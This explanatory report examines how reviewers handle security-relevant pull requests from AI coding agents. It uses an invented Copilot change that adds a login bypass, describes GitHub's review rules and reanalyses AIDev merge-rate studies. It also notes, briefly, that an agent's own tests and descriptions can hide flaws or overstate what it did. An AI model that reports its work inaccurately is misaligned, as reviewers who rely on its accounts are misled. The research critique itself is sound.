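# Security-relevant changes in coding-agent pull requests and how reviewers handle them

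## What happens when a coding agent's pull request touches security?

A coding agent is a program built around a large language model that can carry out a programming task with little help. It searches a project's code, edits files, runs tests and usually submits the result as a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes that others can discuss, approve, reject or merge into the project. On GitHub, the best-known site for hosting code, pull requests give someone other than the author a chance to review a change before it takes effect.

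When a coding agent writes a pull request, the reviewer may be the first person to read the code. Review matters most where a mistake can let an attacker in: login checks, stored passwords and keys, third-party packages, the handling of user input, and the scripts that build and publish the software. Agents now open pull requests that change all of these, and others intended to fix vulnerabilities.

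### From task to merge

In this invented example, a company keeps the code for its staff website in a GitHub repository, which stores a project's files and their history. Most employees log in with a password, but some use single sign-on, where an outside service confirms their identity and the site stores no password for them. When a single sign-on user types something into the password form, the page crashes. Dana, a developer, reports this in an issue, an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests, and assigns it to Copilot, GitHub's agent. She can do this because the company pays for Copilot and an administrator has turned on the agent.

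Copilot works in a temporary environment where, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can explore the code, edit it and run the project's tests. The old login check read:

```
if matches(password, user.password_hash):
    log_in(user)
```

The agent changes it to:

```
if user.password_hash is None or matches(password, user.password_hash):
    log_in(user)
```

The `password_hash` is the scrambled form of a password that the site keeps, and `None` means no password is stored. The site crashed when it compared a typed password with `None`. When the hash is `None`, the new line skips the comparison and lets the visitor in, so anyone who knows the email address of an employee who uses single sign-on can now log in as that employee with any password.

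Copilot opens a pull request titled "Fix crash when single sign-on users submit the login form". The pull request starts as a draft, and a person has to mark it ready before anyone can merge it, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*. The commit, or saved set of edits, names Copilot as author and Dana as co-author. Since March 2026, Copilot's commits have also linked to the log of the agent's session, as GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains.

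The next step is continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests every proposed change. On a Copilot pull request, these runs wait by default until a person clicks a button to start them, because they can have access to the project's secrets and the pull request might have changed the scripts that run. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises looking at the changes before clicking, though a project can also turn off the wait. Dana clicks the button, and every test passes.

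Dana asks a colleague, Tomas, to review. Anyone who can read the repository may review a pull request, which on a public project includes any GitHub user. GitHub's *About pull request reviews* lists three possible verdicts for a formal review: comment, approve and request changes. Tomas reads the changed files and approves. He could instead have left a remark in the pull request's discussion without submitting a formal review. GitHub stores these remarks separately from formal reviews.

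Whether his verdict is binding depends on branch protection, the platform rules that block a merge until set conditions are met. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the main conditions. An administrator can require a certain number of approvals from people with write permission, which lets them change the repository. The administrator can also require approval from the code owner, a person or team named as responsible for certain files, and require that particular CI checks pass. Dana's own approval would not count because she gave Copilot the task. This exception keeps one person from requesting a change and then giving a required approval for it.

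Protection rules have gaps that matter for security. They are optional, do not bind administrators by default, and treat a skipped required check as passed. Without a protection rule, a reviewer's request for changes is "purely informational" (GitHub, *Approving a pull request with required reviews*), and the pull request can still be merged. Since September 2026, administrators can let an approval from Copilot's review feature count toward the required number of approvals (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

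The last step is the merge, which writes the change into the project's main line of code. Dana, Tomas or anyone else with write permission can merge the pull request or set it to merge automatically once it meets all conditions. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) notes that in public repositories, a maintainer, a bot or the developer who launched the agent may merge or close the agent's pull request. If the company had no protection rules, Dana could have merged the faulty login check alone.

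These are GitHub's rules in late 2026. Copilot's coding agent entered public preview in May 2025. Most of the field evidence about agents' security changes comes from pull requests opened before August 2025, so it predates several of the features above.

### Why the tests passed, and what Tomas could see

The company's existing tests confirm that the right password lets an employee in and that a wrong one does not. They use an ordinary account with a stored password, for which the new line behaves exactly like the old one. Copilot added a test that submits the form for a single sign-on account, but it only checks that the page no longer crashes, so it passes even though the page opens the account.

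A test that submits a made-up password for a single sign-on account and expects a refusal would have caught the flaw, but nobody had written one. Tests usually check that a program does what it should for inputs the programmer thought of, while security requires that certain things never happen for any input, including those an attacker picks. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that errors in agents' security code can slip past tests and analysis tools and weaken a system "without immediately observable failures". When the agent writes both the change and its test, the same misunderstanding of the task can also affect both.

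A security scanner might not have helped either. Scanners raise an alert when code matches a known insecure pattern, and an `or` in a condition matches no obviously dangerous pattern. Even when a scanner does raise an alert, it may not point to a flaw that someone could exploit.

So it was up to Tomas to catch the flaw. A reviewer mainly sees a diff, which shows the lines removed and added, with a few unchanged lines around them. Tomas could have found the flaw from the diff alone if he had asked what the new condition does when `password_hash` is `None`. The edit is one line long, so it is quick to read but also easy to approve without scrutiny. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* that small edits are typical of security work and that a minor mistake in one can expose an application to new risks.

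The diff also does not show Tomas which accounts have no stored password. That depends on the contents of the live database and on the sign-up code, which the agent did not touch. If an old import script had created the administrators' accounts without passwords, the flaw would let an attacker take over the whole site, and nothing in the pull request would reveal this. A check that the agent forgot to add is similarly hard to notice because the diff has no line for it. The diff also omits how the agent arrived at its fix. Copilot's session log may record which other fixes the agent tried, but Tomas has to follow the link to find out.

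### Three meanings of "security-relevant"

Researchers and developers use "touches security" for three different properties of a pull request. A *security-purpose* pull request is one whose main stated aim is to prevent, find or repair a security problem; Siddiq and colleagues define their subject in nearly these terms. A *security-sensitive* change alters code or files that security depends on, whether or not this is stated in the pull request. An *introduced weakness* is a security flaw that the pull request adds.

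Dana's pull request changes sensitive code and adds a weakness, but its purpose was to stop a crash. Small alterations to the story give each property on its own:

- **Purpose only.** Copilot leaves the login check alone and adds the missing test, the one that expects a refusal. The aim is to find a security problem. The code that guards the site stays as it was, and the test adds no flaw.
- **Sensitive code only.** Copilot repairs the crash correctly, with the condition `user.password_hash is not None and matches(...)`. The aim is still an ordinary bug fix, and the site is as safe as before, but the edit sits in the middle of the login check.
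- **Weakness only.** To help track down the crash, Copilot changes the site's general error report so that it includes everything the visitor submitted. Employees' passwords now end up in a log file as plain text. The purpose was debugging, and until that day nobody had reason to treat the error report as security code.

A pull request meant to fix a security weakness can also introduce a new one, so Rabbi and colleagues looked for weaknesses in security-related pull requests that agents had opened.

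What a study can find out depends on which meaning of "security-relevant" it uses. If researchers find that maintainers take longer over security-purpose pull requests, we learn how people behave when the title or description mentions security. We learn little about Dana's pull request, whose title mentions a crash and which might be left out of a collection chosen by purpose. Introduced weaknesses are even harder to study because the author and reviewer may both be unaware of them.

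### Whose name is on it

Assigning an issue is one of many ways to start an agent. GitHub's overview of Copilot also lists chat requests, messages in Slack or Microsoft Teams, comments on existing pull requests and security alerts that someone hands to the agent. Copilot can also start on a schedule or whenever a new issue appears, without anyone asking for that particular change. Siddiq and colleagues describe Cognition's Devin as taking tasks through Slack or a web page, while developers start OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code directly, for instance from a code editor or terminal.

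How an agent is launched affects whose name appears on its work. According to Russo, Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, while the other three use the account of the developer who launched them. If Dana had run Claude Code in a terminal, the same faulty line would have reached Tomas under her name, and he would have had to look for smaller signs that an agent wrote it. By default, Claude Code adds a line crediting itself to each commit and to the pull request's description, but users can remove both lines by leaving a setting blank.

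*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) argues that the account that opens a pull request is a poor guide to who wrote it. Among 6,618 pull requests that a widely used dataset had labelled as human, at least 5% disclosed an agent's help in their own text. Authorship is harder to determine when a pull request discloses nothing. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor replied that AI had only completed lines of code as they typed. The commits carried no agent's signature, and the available evidence does not show who was right. Software cannot yet decide such cases reliably. Horikawa and colleagues trained detectors on commits with the signatures hidden, and at most a third of the commits flagged by the best detector carried an agent label.

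### The AIDev dataset

Most research on agents' security changes draws on AIDev, a public collection of agent pull requests on GitHub. Li, Zhang and Hassan built its first version, described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), by searching for traces that each agent leaves. They identified pull requests from Codex, Copilot and Cursor by branches (separate lines of work in a repository) whose names begin with the agent's name, Devin's by its account, and Claude Code's by the phrase "Co-Authored-By: Claude". The search misses a Claude Code pull request if the developer removes that phrase, and Horikawa and colleagues advise treating counts based on such traces as a lower bound on what agents do.

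The version that most security studies use ends on 1 August 2025 and holds 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026, *AIDev*). For a smaller, widely used subset, the dataset also includes the reviews, comments, changed lines and event history needed to study how people responded. This subset has 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like). The threshold excludes most private experiments and abandoned exercises, so the subset describes fairly popular public projects. It would not include a company like Dana's, whose repository is closed.

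The five agents have very unequal shares:

| Agent | Pull requests in the subset | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 65% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 15% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 14% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 5% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 1% |

An average over the whole subset therefore mostly reflects Codex. Collection of Codex pull requests began on 16 May 2025, and the newest pull request in the subset dates from 30 July, so about two-thirds of the data come from eleven weeks early in one product's life. Claude Code has only 459 pull requests before any selection for security, so very few remain once researchers narrow the set. A later release of AIDev runs to the end of March 2026.

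## How do researchers find the security-relevant pull requests, and what do these contain?

AIDev records which agent created each pull request and its task type, such as bug fix, new feature or documentation. Li and colleagues used a language model to assign the task types. There is no task type for security, so researchers have to search for security-relevant pull requests themselves. Two teams searched the same 33,596 pull requests from popular repositories, and one ended up with 1,293 and the other with 675.

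### Two keyword searches

Both teams searched pull request titles and descriptions for security words and then removed false matches. Siddiq and colleagues used 33 keywords, including general terms such as "vulnerability", login terms such as "auth", "password" and "token", names of attacks, privacy laws, and defensive words such as "patch" and "sanitize". They found 2,598 candidate pull requests, each containing at least one keyword.

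Two of the researchers then read the 2,598 candidates and kept the 1,293 whose primary aim was security. They kept every pull request that matched "CVE" (the prefix of the public ID numbers for known vulnerabilities), "vulnerability", "malicious" or "encryption", but only 13% to 37% of the matches for each of "patch", "compliance" and "token". Developers call any small change a patch, and a token can be a login credential or a piece of text that a language model processes.

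Rabbi and colleagues combined lists from three earlier studies into 66 security terms. They added 11 words such as "fix" and "resolve", which counted only when they appeared near a security term. These words could not add any candidates, because a security term was enough on its own. The search found 1,047 candidate pull requests. The most common matches were "injection" (162), "crash" (144), "race" (140) and "payload" (101), all of which are also used in ordinary programming. The team then used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, to classify each candidate as security-related or not, based on its title and description. The model classified 675 as security-related.

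Only the first list includes "auth", "password", "token" and "encryption", and only the second includes "crash", "race" and "bypass". A pull request titled "Add password reset" could therefore enter only the first collection, and one titled "Fix race condition in session cache" could enter only the second. The papers don't report how many pull requests appear in both.

To test whether their labels were consistent, both teams had two people label a sample independently and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

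kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Siddiq and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.91 on 335 of their candidates. About half of all candidates passed, so two people guessing at that rate would agree half the time. A kappa of 0.91 therefore means the raters agreed on about 95 in every 100 candidates.

Rabbi and colleagues had two people label a sample of the 675 pull requests that Gemini had accepted. Their paper reports a kappa of 0.79 in the methods section and 0.62 in the discussion of limitations, and does not explain the difference. The gap may matter less than it seems, because a few disagreements lower kappa sharply when nearly every item gets the same label. If both people had said yes to 90% of the sample, a kappa of 0.79 would mean they agreed on 96% of it, and 0.62 would mean they agreed on 93%.

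More seriously, the paper does not report how many of Gemini's labels the two people judged correct. Kappa only measures whether they agreed with each other, so it is unclear how many of the 675 really concern security.

### What the keywords missed

A search's *precision* is the share of the items it selects that are relevant, and its *recall* is the share of all relevant items that it selects. The first team's keywords had a precision of 49.8%, so about half of the pull requests they matched were not security-relevant. The team removed these by reading every candidate, but this could not improve recall because the team never read the pull requests that the keywords missed.

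Siddiq and colleagues describe their keyword search as a high-recall first pass and expect few misses because the list is broad, but they did not inspect any of the 30,998 pull requests that matched no keyword. If just 1% of those had a security purpose, the search missed about 310 and its recall was 81%. At 4%, roughly the rate the team found in the whole corpus, it missed about 1,240, nearly as many as it found. Checking a random sample of the unmatched pull requests would have narrowed this range. For example, finding none with a security purpose among 300 would have suggested a rate of at most about 1%.

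Rabbi and colleagues did not measure recall either. They checked none of the 372 candidates that Gemini rejected and none of the 32,549 pull requests that matched no keyword. They acknowledge that their manual check could find wrongly accepted pull requests but not wrongly rejected ones.

Neither search covered the text of linked issues, which may contain some of the missing information. In the first team's collection, 452 pull requests link to an issue, and 46% of those issues contain a security keyword. Siddiq and colleagues argue that a pull request linked to a security issue usually describes the problem too, but they could only observe this among pull requests that had already matched a keyword. This omission probably matters most for Copilot, since 81% of its security pull requests link to an existing issue. A developer may explain the danger in the issue, and Copilot may then describe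 only the edit.

Both searches are also limited to changes whose text mentions security in some form. Siddiq and colleagues define security-related pull requests to include any whose code changes involve login logic or cryptography, but when they labelled candidates, they counted only those whose primary aim was security. The total number of security-sensitive changes in the corpus is therefore unknown, since their count of 1,293 covers only pull requests with that aim.

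Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel (2026), in *Who Said CVE?*, ran a stricter text search on the same corpus, looking for formal vulnerability identifiers. They found only 34 pull requests in which an agent's account had mentioned one. This probably undercounts agents' work, because Codex, Cursor and Claude Code post through a developer's account. Even this search produced false hits. The researchers had to exclude one repository of templates for detecting vulnerabilities, where a single pull request listed 120 different CVE numbers without fixing any of them.

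The same three researchers have since planned a larger study, described in *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026). They will compare identifiers and informal security wording with scans of the code before and after each change. They will also check a language model's labels against human ones and report both precision and recall. But they plan to sample and scan only pull requests whose text contains an identifier or a security phrase, so they would still miss security-sensitive changes whose descriptions contain neither.

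### Searching by file path or by code

One way around silent descriptions is to select pull requests by the files they change. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, did this to study changes to the files that control how software is built, packaged and run. They sorted each file with fixed rules, applied in this order:

1. Files with an unmistakable role count as infrastructure. Examples are anything in `.github/workflows/`, where projects keep their CI scripts, and any `Dockerfile`, which describes how to package a program.
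2. Test files come out next, so that a test script does not pass for infrastructure.
3. Shell scripts in folders such as `scripts/` or `tools/` also count as infrastructure.
4. The rest is application code, application settings or general maintenance.

These rules find a changed build script whether or not anyone mentions it, but they cannot distinguish a corrected comment in that script from a line that exposes a password. The researcher also has to decide in advance which files matter. Because these rules come from a study of deployment, they classify login code as ordinary application code and lockfiles, which fix the exact versions of third-party packages, as maintenance. A study of security would need a different list of files.

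Researchers can also search the added code for weaknesses. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) matched added lines against text patterns for eight types of weakness, such as passwords written into the code or database queries built by joining pieces of text. The patterns cover three programming languages, so the study analysed only 7,708 of the agents' 33,596 pull requests. Of those, 2.9% contained a match.

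Like any scanner alert, a match may not be a real flaw, and one badly written pattern can distort the results. Kraishan's first pattern for path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder, also matched ordinary import lines. This inflated the count for that type about 150-fold until Kraishan tightened the pattern. A scan for weaknesses also misses good security work, since a correct repair of a vulnerability should contain nothing that matches the patterns.

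### One faulty login check, four searches

Dana's pull request from the earlier example shows how these methods differ. Its title is "Fix crash when single sign-on users submit the login form". Suppose Copilot's description says that the form crashed because single sign-on accounts have no stored password, and that the change handles the missing value and adds a test. The edits are in `app/login.py` and `tests/test_login.py`.

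The first team's search selects the pull request as a candidate because it contains the word "password". Human readers then exclude it because its primary aim is to fix a crash.

**Keywords and a language model.** The pull request is also a candidate under the second team's method, because "crash" is on its keyword list. Gemini then receives only the title and description. Neither mentions an attack or a vulnerability, so Gemini would probably classify the pull request as not security-relevant.

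**File path.** Soualhi and Suleiman's rules classify one file as a test and the other as application code, so the pull request does not count as an infrastructure change. A list of paths that included login files would select it, but also every harmless edit to those files.

Kraishan's scan of the added code covers eight weakness types, none of which includes a condition that skips the password check. However, a pattern for hardcoded passwords might match the made-up password in Copilot's new test and raise an alert about that harmless file.

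As used in these studies, all four methods would miss the change that lets anyone log in as certain employees. Siddiq and colleagues compare their security pull requests with all the others, so their study would also put this change in the comparison group. That group contains an unknown number of sensitive changes, which could make any difference in how reviewers treat the two groups harder to detect.

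### How often each agent does security work

The 1,293 pull requests are 3.8% of the corpus, and the 675 are 2.0%. The next table shows how much of each agent's output is in each collection. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the second team's counts.

| Agent | Siddiq and colleagues | Rabbi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14.6% | 7.2% (33) |
| Copilot | 10.0% | 5.7% (282) |
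| Devin | 7.6% | 3.4% (164) |
| Cursor | 5.0% | 3.5% (54) |
| Codex | 1.3% | 0.7% (142) |

The order is almost the same in both columns, and in both Claude Code's share is about eleven times that of Codex. The ranking is therefore unlikely to come from one team's choice of keywords. It could still come from the length of the agents' descriptions, since a longer description has more chances to contain a keyword in either search. In the first collection, the median description has 42 words for Codex, 336 for Copilot and 421 for Claude Code. Three-quarters of the closed security pull requests are also in the third of the corpus with the longest descriptions. This may be because security work needs more explanation, but neither team tested how much of the gap between agents comes from length.

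The agents also mostly work in different repositories. Russo found that only 8.3% of the repositories had received pull requests from two or more of the five agents, so differences between agents largely reflect differences between projects. Web projects account for 76% of Devin's security pull requests, while data and machine-learning projects account for the largest share of Codex's, at 38%. Claude Code's high share is based on only 67 pull requests in the first collection.

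The share of security-relevant pull requests was roughly 4% to 6% in most months. It rose to 11.4% in March 2025, when Devin opened many pull requests in security-sensitive repositories.

### What the pull requests contain

Siddiq and colleagues sorted their 1,293 pull requests by the main kind of change:

| Category | Number | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Security feature | 554 | New or extended login, permission, encryption or audit functions |
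| Vulnerability fix | 506 | Repair of a specific flaw, with or without a CVE number |
| Configuration or compliance | 134 | Security settings, access rules and policy files |
| Dependency update | 113 | New versions of third-party packages |

The numbers add up to 1,307 because 14 pull requests count in two categories. The largest category is new functionality, so a "security pull request" in this study is often one where an agent built or extended a protection. About half of Copilot's security pull requests are vulnerability fixes, while 69% of Claude Code's are security features. Configuration and compliance work makes up 18% of Codex's, the largest share for any agent.

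The paper gives three examples of repairs. One pull request closed an open redirect, a flaw that lets an attacker use a link to a trusted site to send visitors somewhere else. The agent added a check on the address the visitor had come from. Another pull request cleaned up newline characters and added tests to prevent header injection, in which an attacker slips extra instructions into the header of a web message. The third upgraded the JavaScript package protobufjs because the old version had a known vulnerability, CVE-2023-36665.

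The researchers also recorded every action each pull request described, so one pull request can count in several categories. The most common actions were restructuring code (957), testing (755), documentation (692) and error handling (595). Input validation, which checks data from users before the program relies on it, appears in 434 pull requests, about a third of the total. Authentication and authorization, which control who can log in and what they may do, appear in 377.

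Security edits often arrive with other work. Dependency management appears in 367 pull requests, but only 113 have a dependency update as a main purpose. In the others, the reviewer of a login feature or a bug fix also has to judge a change of packages. The stated motives are also mixed, with "functionality improvement" appearing in 890 pull requests and "vulnerability mitigation" in 741. The researchers took these actions and motives mainly from titles and descriptions, so the counts reflect what the agents reported doing. An agent that claims to validate input may do it badly or only in part.

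### What the corpus represents

All these numbers come from pull requests dated between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025, about 95% of them from April 2025 onwards. The agents have since become much more capable, and developers may now give them different work.

The corpus is not a random sample of GitHub either. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) points out that a repository enters AIDev because someone there used a recognised agent. The popular public projects in AIDev were therefore also early to try agents. A company with mandatory security review may handle the same changes quite differently.

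A few projects also supply much of the data. One repository, mochilang/mochi, has 8,913 pull requests, more than a quarter of the corpus. Half of the corpus comes from 22 repositories, while the median repository supplies two pull requests. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) kept only merged pull requests in five common languages, and mochilang/mochi supplied 39% of those that remained.

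The 1,293 security pull requests come from 520 repositories, most of which supplied only one. The remaining pull requests are spread less evenly, with at least a quarter coming from mochilang/mochi. This makes comparisons between the two groups harder to interpret, because the habits of that repository's maintainers can be mistaken for the normal treatment of agents' work. Codex complicates the comparison in a similar way, since it wrote 65% of the corpus but only about a fifth of the security pull requests.

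### Selections from newer data

Later versions of AIDev still lack recent pull requests. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) used a version downloaded in August 2026, with 71,677 pull requests from six agents, but the newest date from October 2025. Codex still accounts for half of the pull requests.

In the release that runs to March 2026, many records lack the list of changed files. Soualhi and Suleiman found that the missing share rose from zero in January 2025 to 66% in March 2026. They therefore limited their study to June and July 2025, but even in those months 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests had no usable file list. Searching the 2026 records by file path would miss most of the relevant pull requests. The missing lists may be recoverable, since a different dataset they used for the same two months lacked only about 1% of its file lists.

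The missing Claude Code records matter more now than they would have in 2025. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched a 2026 snapshot of public code for agents' traces and attributed half of the commits it found to Claude Code, which accounts for 1% of the pull requests in the AIDev subset. The two shares aren't directly comparable because commits and pull requests are different units, and Claude Code's share of commits may be inflated because its default signature makes its work easy to find. Even so, a corpus made up mostly of Codex pull requests poorly represents how people used agents in 2026.

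Two newer selections include data from 2026, though both start from commits rather than pull requests. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collects real users' sessions with coding agents, scanned the code before and after every commit. A third of the new alerts came from a single rule, which flags CI scripts that refer to a third-party component by a label its owner can later attach to different code.

Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, started from confirmed vulnerabilities. They collected all 35,774 security advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026. These public notices describe vulnerabilities and often link to the commits that fixed them. They searched the linked commits for traces of agents and discarded 29 advisories where a person's name had matched an agent's. This left 469 advisories, most published in 2026. For 448 of these, the commit credited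 an agent, most often Claude. For the other 21, the only evidence was an instruction or settings file for an agent, which does not prove that the agent wrote the fix.

Researchers using this method don't have to guess whether a change concerns security, because the advisory shows that it does. GitHub rated 200 of the 469 vulnerabilities as high severity and 49 as critical. But the selection contains only fixes for published vulnerabilities, so it leaves out new login features, unannounced fixes and flaws that nobody has found yet. It also does not record whether anyone reviewed the fix before it was merged.

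## Do reviewers look harder at agents' security changes?

In 2025, projects rejected agents' pull requests more often when the agents set out to improve security. They also took longer to close these pull requests and left more comments on them. Siddiq and colleagues, who measured these differences, conclude that people scrutinise agents' security work more closely, and that the penalty for working on security is 3.7 times as large for an agent as for a human author. But most of the gap in acceptance comes from which agents wrote the pull requests, and neither waiting times nor comment counts show how carefully anyone read the code.

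### The raw comparison

Siddiq and colleagues found 1,293 security-purpose pull requests in AIDev, of which 1,130 had closed. They compared those 1,130 with the 30,154 other closed pull requests in the corpus. Agents wrote all of them between December 2024 and July 2025.

| | Security-purpose | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Closed pull requests | 1,130 | 30,154 |
| Merge rate | 61.5% | 77.3% |
| Median time to close | 3.92 hours | 0.11 hours |
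| Mean time to close | 97.5 hours | 38.3 hours |
| Comments per pull request | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Formal review events per pull request | 1.8 | 0.8 |

These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The team compared waiting times with the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other, so a few pull requests that stayed open for months can't determine the result.

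Siddiq and colleagues use a low merge rate and a long wait as rough proxies for scrutiny, because GitHub doesn't record how carefully reviewers read. A careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong will approve a change, and a good change may be rejected without a close reading because the project no longer wants it. If agents write worse security code than other code, projects will merge a smaller share of it even when reviewers apply the same standard to everything.

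Reviewers might also be less receptive to security changes regardless of who writes them. To check this, Siddiq and colleagues confirmed 634 security pull requests by human authors in the same repositories. Projects merged 79.2% of these and 83.5% of people's other pull requests, a gap of 4.3 percentage points (p = 0.011). The gap for agents is 15.8 points, about 3.7 times as large. Agents' merge rate is 6.2 points below people's on ordinary pull requests and 17.7 points below on security ones. The researchers interpret this difference as a sign that reviewers are especially wary of agents' security changes.

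The low merge rate doesn't depend on one team's keywords. In Rabbi and colleagues' separate selection of 675 security pull requests, projects had merged 354, or 61.8% of the closed ones, and rejected 219. But that selection comes from the same corpus and has a similar mix of agents. It also includes only security pull requests, so it can't be used to measure the gap between security and other pull requests.

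### Long descriptions, low merge rates

Siddiq and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that large changes are harder to review. The security pull requests touched 30 files on average, while the others touched 15. The team sorted all closed pull requests into three groups by the number of words in the description, a rough measure of size, and compared merge rates within each group.

| Description | Security-purpose | Other | Gap |
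|---|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% of 125 | 84.6% of 10,175 | −1.8 points |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% of 153 | 84.1% of 11,220 | −2.2 points |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% of 852 | 60.2% of 8,759 | 6.8 points |

Security pull requests with short or medium descriptions were merged slightly more often than other pull requests with descriptions of similar length. Only those with long descriptions were merged less often. Long descriptions went with low merge rates in both groups, and three-quarters of the security pull requests had them, compared with 29% of the others. This lowers the average merge rate for security pull requests regardless of what reviewers think about security.

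Siddiq and colleagues don't correct the merge rates for description length, but their table makes this possible. If the other pull requests had had the same mix of description lengths as the security ones, projects would have merged about 66.1% of them, and the gap would be 4.6 points instead of 15.8. Siddiq and colleagues write that the overall gap "reflects primarily a size confound". Yet they use the uncorrected 15.8 points to calculate their factor of 3.7, and in their abstract they present the lower merge rate as a reflection of heightened scrutiny.

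The small and medium groups together contain only 278 security pull requests, so sampling error could be hiding a penalty of up to about two points in them.

Description length is also an odd measure of size, because the agent writes the description and some agents write much more than others. Even among vulnerability fixes, the median description is 37 words for Codex, 356 for Copilot and 477 for Claude Code. Sorting pull requests by description length therefore partly sorts them by agent, and projects merge some agents' work much more often than others'.

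### Which agents are in each group

Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests in the corpus, and projects merged about 86% of them whether or not they concerned security. Copilot and Devin together wrote 29%, and projects merged about half of those. Among closed security pull requests, however, 64% came from Copilot and Devin and 24% from Codex. This mix of agents would give the security group a much lower merge rate even if reviewers treated security changes like any others.

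Siddiq and colleagues don't correct for this, but their published figures are enough to do so. The calculation that follows is not theirs.

It needs the number of closed security pull requests for each agent, which the merge rates imply. Cursor's rate of 76.47%, for example, fits 52 merges out of 68 closed pull requests. Repeating this for each agent gives counts that add up to the published totals of 1,130 closed and 695 merged. The next step is to ask how many merges each agent would have had if projects had accepted its security work exactly as often as its other work:

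| Agent | Closed security pull requests | Merged | Merge rate of its other pull requests | Merges expected at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58 | 34 | 73.6% | 42.7 |
| Copilot | 375 | 186 | 55.5% | 208.1 |
| Devin | 353 | 184 | 55.8% | 197.0 |
| Cursor | 68 | 52 | 74.5% | 50.7 |
| Codex | 276 | 239 | 85.8% | 236.8 |
| All | 1,130 | 695 | | 735.3 |

The expected merge rate is 65.1% (735.3 of 1,130 security pull requests). The actual rate was 61.5%, so adjusting for the mix of agents reduces the gap from 15.8 percentage points to about 3.6. The raw gap is equivalent to 179 fewer merged security pull requests. The mix of agents accounts for about 138 of these, leaving about 40.

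The agents' gap of 3.6 points is slightly smaller than the 4.3-point gap for human authors, but the estimates are too uncertain to rank. If we treat each pull request as independent, the agents' gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 6 points and the human gap from about 1 to 8. These figures show no sign that working on security disadvantages agents more than people, let alone 3.7 times more.

The mix of agents can also explain why the merge-rate gap between agents and people widens from 6.2 to 17.7 points. With the security group's mix of agents, the expected merge rate for ordinary pull requests is 65.1%, which is 18.4 points below the 83.5% for people. The 17.7-point gap on security pull requests is no larger.

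The 3.6-point gap is an average, and the gap varied widely by agent. Claude Code's security pull requests did 15.0 points worse than its other pull requests, Copilot's did 5.9 points worse and Devin's 3.7 points worse, while Cursor's did 2.0 points better and Codex's 0.8 points better. If each agent's share of the security pull requests had matched its share of the whole corpus, which is mostly Codex, the average gap would be only about 1 point. The estimates for individual agents are also uncertain. Claude Code's gap is based on 58 closed pull requests and could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 points, and Devin's is small enough to be chance.

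The two corrections overlap, so their effects can't be added together to show that the gap disappears. Codex writes short descriptions and has a high merge rate, so correcting for length also removes part of the difference between agents, and correcting for agent removes part of the difference between lengths. Separating the two effects would require merge rates for each agent at each length, which the paper doesn't include.

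There is also a case against correcting for size. Security work may need larger changes and longer explanations, and reviewers may reject those more often. A measure of how agents' security work fares in practice should include that effect. But reviewers would be reacting to the size of the change, so a one-line edit to a login check would not get the same scrutiny.

### Repositories and dates

Neither correction accounts for the repository. In their method section, Siddiq and colleagues describe comparing security pull requests with all other closed pull requests in the corpus, and much of that comparison group comes from a single repository, mochilang/mochi. In their discussion of the study's limits, however, they write that they compared security and other pull requests within the same repositories.

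The share of agent pull requests that get reviewed can vary greatly with the choice of repositories. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 38.6% of the 33,596 agent pull requests had received any review. When they kept only repositories that also appeared in AIDev's sample of human pull requests, the figure rose to 71.1% for the same five agents.

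If the human pull requests in Siddiq and colleagues' study come from that narrower set of repositories, the 4.3-point and 15.8-point gaps reflect differences between projects as well as between authors. Some of the pull requests labeled human may also have been opened by bots or coding agents. Duma and colleagues found and removed 1,044 such pull requests from AIDev's human sample, about one in six of the total.

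Timing also complicates the comparison, most clearly for Devin. It wrote 133 of the 135 security pull requests that closed in the first quarter of 2025, and projects merged about 42% of them. The published totals imply that projects merged about 58% of Devin's security pull requests in the remaining months, which is higher than the 55.8% for its other work over the whole period. The lower merge rate for Devin's security pull requests might therefore come entirely from a few early months, when the product was newer and many of its pull requests went to security-sensitive projects. Quarterly merge rates for its other work would settle this, but the paper doesn't give them.

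Correcting for these factors could shrink, eliminate or widen the remaining 3.6-point difference. A fair comparison would match each security pull request with a non-security one of similar size, opened by the same agent in the same repository at about the same time.

### Waiting time is not reading time

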